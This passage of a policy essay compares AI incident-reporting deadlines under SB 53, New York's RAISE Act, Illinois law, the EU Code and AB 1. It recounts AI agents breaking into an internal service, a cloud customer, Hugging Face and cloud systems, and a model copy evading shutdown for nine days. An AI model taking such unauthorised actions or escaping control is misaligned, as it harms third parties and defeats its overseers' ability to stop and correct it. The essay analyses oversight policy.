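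Most of what could have limited the damage had to happen before the worm spread. Security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Owners who installed it were safe. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, since no administrator can react within seconds.

If an AI model wrote and released a similar worm today, a report filed within the Code's five-day deadline could not slow the infection, but it could still help with the cleanup. Slammer was easy to notice because it kept flooding the network. Moore and colleagues warn that a quieter worm might stop spreading after ten minutes and lie dormant on tens of thousands of machines, where its author could use it later. Investigators might need hours or days to identify such an attack, and might never find every infected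 machine. A developer that found the worm's code in its logs could tell them what to look for.

Slammer is an extreme case. The number of machines infected by Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes. That was slow enough for people to notice the worm while it was still spreading, but the number would have doubled almost 39 times in 24 hours if the worm had not run out of machines to infect. The AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026 were slower still, because the attackers or agents broke into particular organisations over days or weeks instead of spreading automatically.

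### Whether the long deadlines matter

Each deadline is a maximum, and a responsible developer that finds its model has helped cause an outbreak will not wait until the fifteenth day to report it. But a legal limit matters most for a company that is reluctant to report, perhaps because its lawyers are worried about lawsuits. Under SB 53, such a company can report to OES on the fifteenth day and still be on time, although the outbreak described above would by then have about 25 times as many infections as on the first day. The EU's rules are better suited to fast harm because the Code also requires developers to report without undue delay.

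An appendix to the Code lists features that can contribute to a systemic risk, including irreversible harm and "high velocity", which means that the risk can develop faster than anyone can reduce it. Signatories consider these features when they identify risks, including before they put a model on the market. The reporting deadlines, however, don't depend on how fast a harm is growing.

Other emergency systems do not wait for an AI developer to report an incident. Doctors can isolate patients and laboratories can identify a virus without knowing that a chatbot helped someone make it. Network operators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, when no AI law existed. For most fast-spreading harms, these responders will do more to contain the damage than OES or the AI Office.

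But Slammer also shows that capable people can respond quickly and still be too late. And the developer may have information that nobody else does. It might learn from its logs that someone had asked how to make a virus resist a particular drug, which doctors would want to know before relying on that drug. It might also learn who was responsible and whether that person planned another release. This information makes a prompt report worth requiring, even though other people will do most of the containment.

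California's 24-hour rule partly addresses the concern about danger to life. The limit is reasonable for a disease, because infections in the outbreak grow by only about a quarter in 24 hours. If a developer reported on time, officials would face nearly the same problem as they would have a day earlier.

The rule's weakness is that it usually applies only after someone has been harmed. It would not cover stolen weights that nobody had yet used to hurt anyone, even if the thief had threatened to use them in an attack. It also would not cover the outbreak while serious cases were below the catastrophic threshold, unless the model had escaped control or deceived its developer.

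A 24-hour deadline is also far too long for a worm as fast as Slammer. Slammer disabled data-entry terminals at the 911 call centre in Bellevue, Washington, so a worm can put lives at risk even if its author intends no physical harm. A call to the police the next morning might have helped the centre prepare for another attack, but the staff would already have worked a night or a day without their terminals.

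## Newer laws and proposals to change the deadlines

New York and Illinois have passed laws with a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and a bill introduced in California in December 2026 would allow only 24 hours. New York's deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. But the length of a deadline matters only if an event triggers the reporting requirement and the clock has started. Some newer proposals would change what triggers the requirement or when the clock starts, and others would change what officials can do after reading a report.

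### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As in California, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

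The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has. The text does not specify which applies if the dates differ, but the earlier date makes more sense. A developer nearly always has a reasonable belief before it is certain, so the "reasonable belief" wording would have no effect if the developer could wait until it was certain.

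Suppose a frontier model controlling a forklift breaks a worker's leg. On 1 March 2027, the developer sees logs that strongly suggest the model ignored a command to stop, and on 15 March its engineers confirm it. The developer would have to report the incident by 4 March in New York and, if "discovery" means confirmation, by 30 March in California. New York's shorter reporting period accounts for 12 days of the 26-day difference, and its earlier start accounts for the other 14.

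Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The most urgent incidents have a 24-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Illinois also requires independent audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement the law's most notable addition to the other states' rules. An auditor might find an incident that the company had failed to report.

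New York and Illinois did not expand the range of incidents that developers must report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's four categories, and Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three therefore does not affect events outside that definition. A developer that discovers a user's planned nerve agent attack, or the theft of weights that nobody has yet misused, has no more duty to report it in New York or Illinois than in California.

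New York's law is narrower than California's in one respect: it covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company could run an unreleased model entirely on computers outside the state without having to report incidents involving it to New York.

New York's law does make it more likely that someone will act on a report. Large developers must give the office three named contacts, which could save hours when an official needs to reach someone who can stop a model. Their fees also fund the office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, so it should be able to hire people to read the reports.

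John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and defends their common approach. Bailey argues that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI, so lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose what they do. His argument supports keeping technical safety methods out of a statute, but it is a poor defence of the shared definition, which is itself a fixed list that legislators wrote before AI agents had attacked companies on their own initiative.

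The shortest deadline may in practice apply across the country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. A company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California.

### Proposals for California

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. It also wants stronger cybersecurity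 requirements throughout development.

This definition requires no injury, and the word "could" suggests that it covers some attacks that fail. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly fits it. The agents' earlier takeover of an internal OpenAI service probably does not, because the service belonged to OpenAI and not to a third party. The definition would also exclude agents that fill an open wiki with messages, unless they attacked the site's security. The request is mainly about detection, which a reporting deadline cannot speed up.

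In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes on several subjects, including shutdown mechanisms and expanded incident reporting, as Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, recounts. On 18 November the Governor of California announced the results, which Newsom's administration had prepared with four outside experts and in consultation with OES. The main recommendations would:

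- expand safety incident reporting
- require companies to have verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment

The announcement does not give a deadline in hours for the expanded reporting. The shutdown power could matter more than a new deadline, because OES can currently do little with an alarming report except pass it on. Verifying the protocols also matters, because a company may believe it can stop a model and then discover in an emergency that it has lost track of some running copies.

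Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once in office. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would broaden what triggers a report, shorten both deadlines and let OES issue emergency orders. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) states that OES could use these orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one. The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

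| | SB 53 | New York and Illinois | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Four categories | The same four categories | Wider, to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 training operations to 10^25, the EU's figure. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, provided some technical problems are fixed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Other bills introduced at the same time go well beyond incident reporting. SB 27 would let the state limit how fast AI capabilities advance, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

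None of this changes the 15-day rule yet. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators approve an urgency clause. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

Someone also has to read the faster reports, and AB 1's deadlines would require triage staff on duty at night and at weekends. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues argue that California should secure enough information about serious incidents and decide early how to triage it. They warn that acting too soon may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Wider reporting is one of the less burdensome ways to address this dilemma, because it gives officials evidence without telling developers how to build their models.

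### Federal rules that could replace the state deadlines

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared in September. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that calling for a federal bill to handle the problem was "no longer credible".

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state laws may face challenges under the order. But an executive order does not repeal a state statute, so the state deadlines still apply unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

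Several federal proposals would override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI finds that the draft would impose federal incident reporting similar to that in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The same week, OpenAI proposed a similar plan, which would write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

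Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warns that, as the bill is drafted, its ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties. If the federal reporting duty fell with them, developers might have no incident reporting deadline.

One argument for a single national law is that differing state rules are costly and confusing, as Londono (2026) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute. This argument is reasonable for audits and safety standards but weaker for incident reports, because California, New York and Illinois ask for the same four pieces of information, and a developer can send much the same text to each.

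New York and Illinois, like California, let a state agency accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. New York also requires a developer that chooses this option to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time as the original, a requirement missing from California's law.

### Reporting failures before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena start with which incidents trigger a report. They argue that if companies report only mass deaths or enormous losses, the government learns little it did not already know. At the least, they would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has suffered harm.

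They would go further and require developers to report information likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks. Such information might be unexpected, point to advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. A developer would have to report that its model had deceived it or escaped control, but the duty to report would not depend on proving either.

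A trigger this wide is also vague, because developers have to judge what counts as unexpected and may judge differently. In 2025, the Governor's experts listed defining reportable events among the likely challenges, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list by regulation, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that officials have come to understand well. They accept a wide trigger only for light duties, and would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

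They favor looser deadlines than New York does. They think only a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from the police or others, and that companies could describe many of the rest in periodic reports. They would let companies send a simple notice first and a thorough account later when writing a fast report would interfere with stopping the harm.

The thorough account would include details that SB 53's form leaves out: whether any of the harm is continuing, how hard it was to regain control, and when the company intends to restart its tests and with what safeguards. Agencies would also have the power to investigate if the account was inadequate, and could warn other companies that might have the same weakness.

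*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a larger role for the agency. After a developer reported an incident, the agency would help change the developer's security and safety procedures to prevent another. This would work only if the agency knew enough about the developer's systems to improve them.

### A short notice first

The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive already stages its reports in this way, at 24 hours, 72 hours and a month after that. It covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption or considerable damage as well as those that have caused it, so a company does not have to wait for damage to occur before reporting.

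In the early warning, the company states, where relevant, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. In the 72-hour notice, it includes any available technical traces of the attacker. It doesn't have to give the likely cause or the remedies until the final report.

The directive also requires officials to respond to the early warning without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible. Their response must include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. SB 53 and the Code of Practice set deadlines for developers but not for officials' replies.

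Suppose an AI developer under the same timetable discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied its model weights. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it sends a few lines saying that someone has stolen the weights and that it suspects a crime. Officials reply by Wednesday morning if possible. By Thursday the developer reports, as far as it knows, which model the intruder copied and how they got in. A month later it explains the cause. Under the Code the first report would be due on Saturday and would have to cover seven points.

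The Tuesday notice summons help and the final report teaches, so neither has to be timed to suit the other.

### Objections to wider and faster reporting

A wide trigger could bury serious incidents under trivial ones, because models misbehave often in testing. The size of this problem depends on which incidents the trigger covers. The Governor's announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even 100 such reports in six months would come to about four a week, which a small office could read. A duty to report every attempt to cheat on a test would produce many more, so periodic summaries suit those cases better.

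Writing reports can also take people away from containing the harm. This is a strong objection to a deadline that requires a finished analysis, but a much weaker one to a deadline that requires only a few lines, which a lawyer or manager can send while the engineers keep working. AB 1's one-hour limit makes it harder to divide the work this way, because someone has to decide whether lives are in danger before reporting, and the only person who knows may be the engineer trying to stop the model. Officials could ease the problem by accepting reports by phone and forgiving honest mistakes.

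Early reports may contain details that would help an attacker, such as a software flaw that nobody has fixed. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but a hacker could still break into the state's files. Leaving the technical details out of the first notice can reduce this risk, but other companies may need those details to protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws already prevent agencies from sharing what they learn from developers' assessments of internal use.

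A reporting duty based on knowledge can also reward ignorance, which is a harder problem. A developer that monitors its models closely will have more incidents to report than one that barely looks. New York's reasonable-belief rule does not solve this, because the developer still has to learn the facts. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies risk less by being candid. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training addresses the problem more directly.

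One objection to the monitoring duty is that it costs money every day, while reporting costs money only when something goes wrong. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, says the proposal could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. He accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules, warning that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs.

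Mowshowitz rejects this complaint about AB 1. He argues that the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies, which puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The bill reserves its strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, but its lower computing threshold would also bring smaller companies under the basic duties. A short incident report is a modest burden for these smaller companies, but continuous monitoring on the scale OpenAI can afford might be a serious one.

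### What the changes would have done in July 2026

A shorter deadline alone would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, because OES concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's trigger, which New York and Illinois also use. AB 1 has a wider trigger that is meant to cover the attack. If its 24-hour deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible, the report would have been due on 21 July, the same day OpenAI told the public.

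The outcome could have been different only if the trigger had also covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July. Arnold and Llerena's test would cover the takeover as a security failure, but their preferred timetable might still have allowed a report weeks later, because they count the Hugging Face breach itself among the events that do not need rapid reporting. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A 72-hour deadline would have ended the day after the restart, while an NIS 2-style 24-hour notice would have been due the day before it.

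An official who read that notice could have asked Arnold and Llerena's question about when the tests would restart and with what safeguards. The company might well have given a reassuring answer, but an official with emergency powers could still have ordered it to keep the tests stopped until someone independent had checked the environment. That order would probably have protected Hugging Face, but issuing it would have taken unusual confidence, because the fault seemed to have harmed nobody outside the company.

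AB 1's embedded evaluators might have had a better chance of spotting the pattern than an official reading a short notice, because they could also have seen the warnings from May and June. But they might still have missed it, as OpenAI's own leaders did.

OpenAI's proposal would have been most likely to help on 9 July, when the agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, two days before they reached Hugging Face. If mandatory monitoring had caught this attack on a third party and staff had stopped the tests at once, they could have prevented the larger intrusion. But OpenAI already had a monitor that raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff let that test continue.

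Verified shutdown protocols would have helped later, when OpenAI took nine days to find and stop the last version of its research model. Early notice could also have helped then. If officials had known about the 5 July takeover, they might have connected it with Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July and called OpenAI that day, four days before the company made the connection itself. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, but the call might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.
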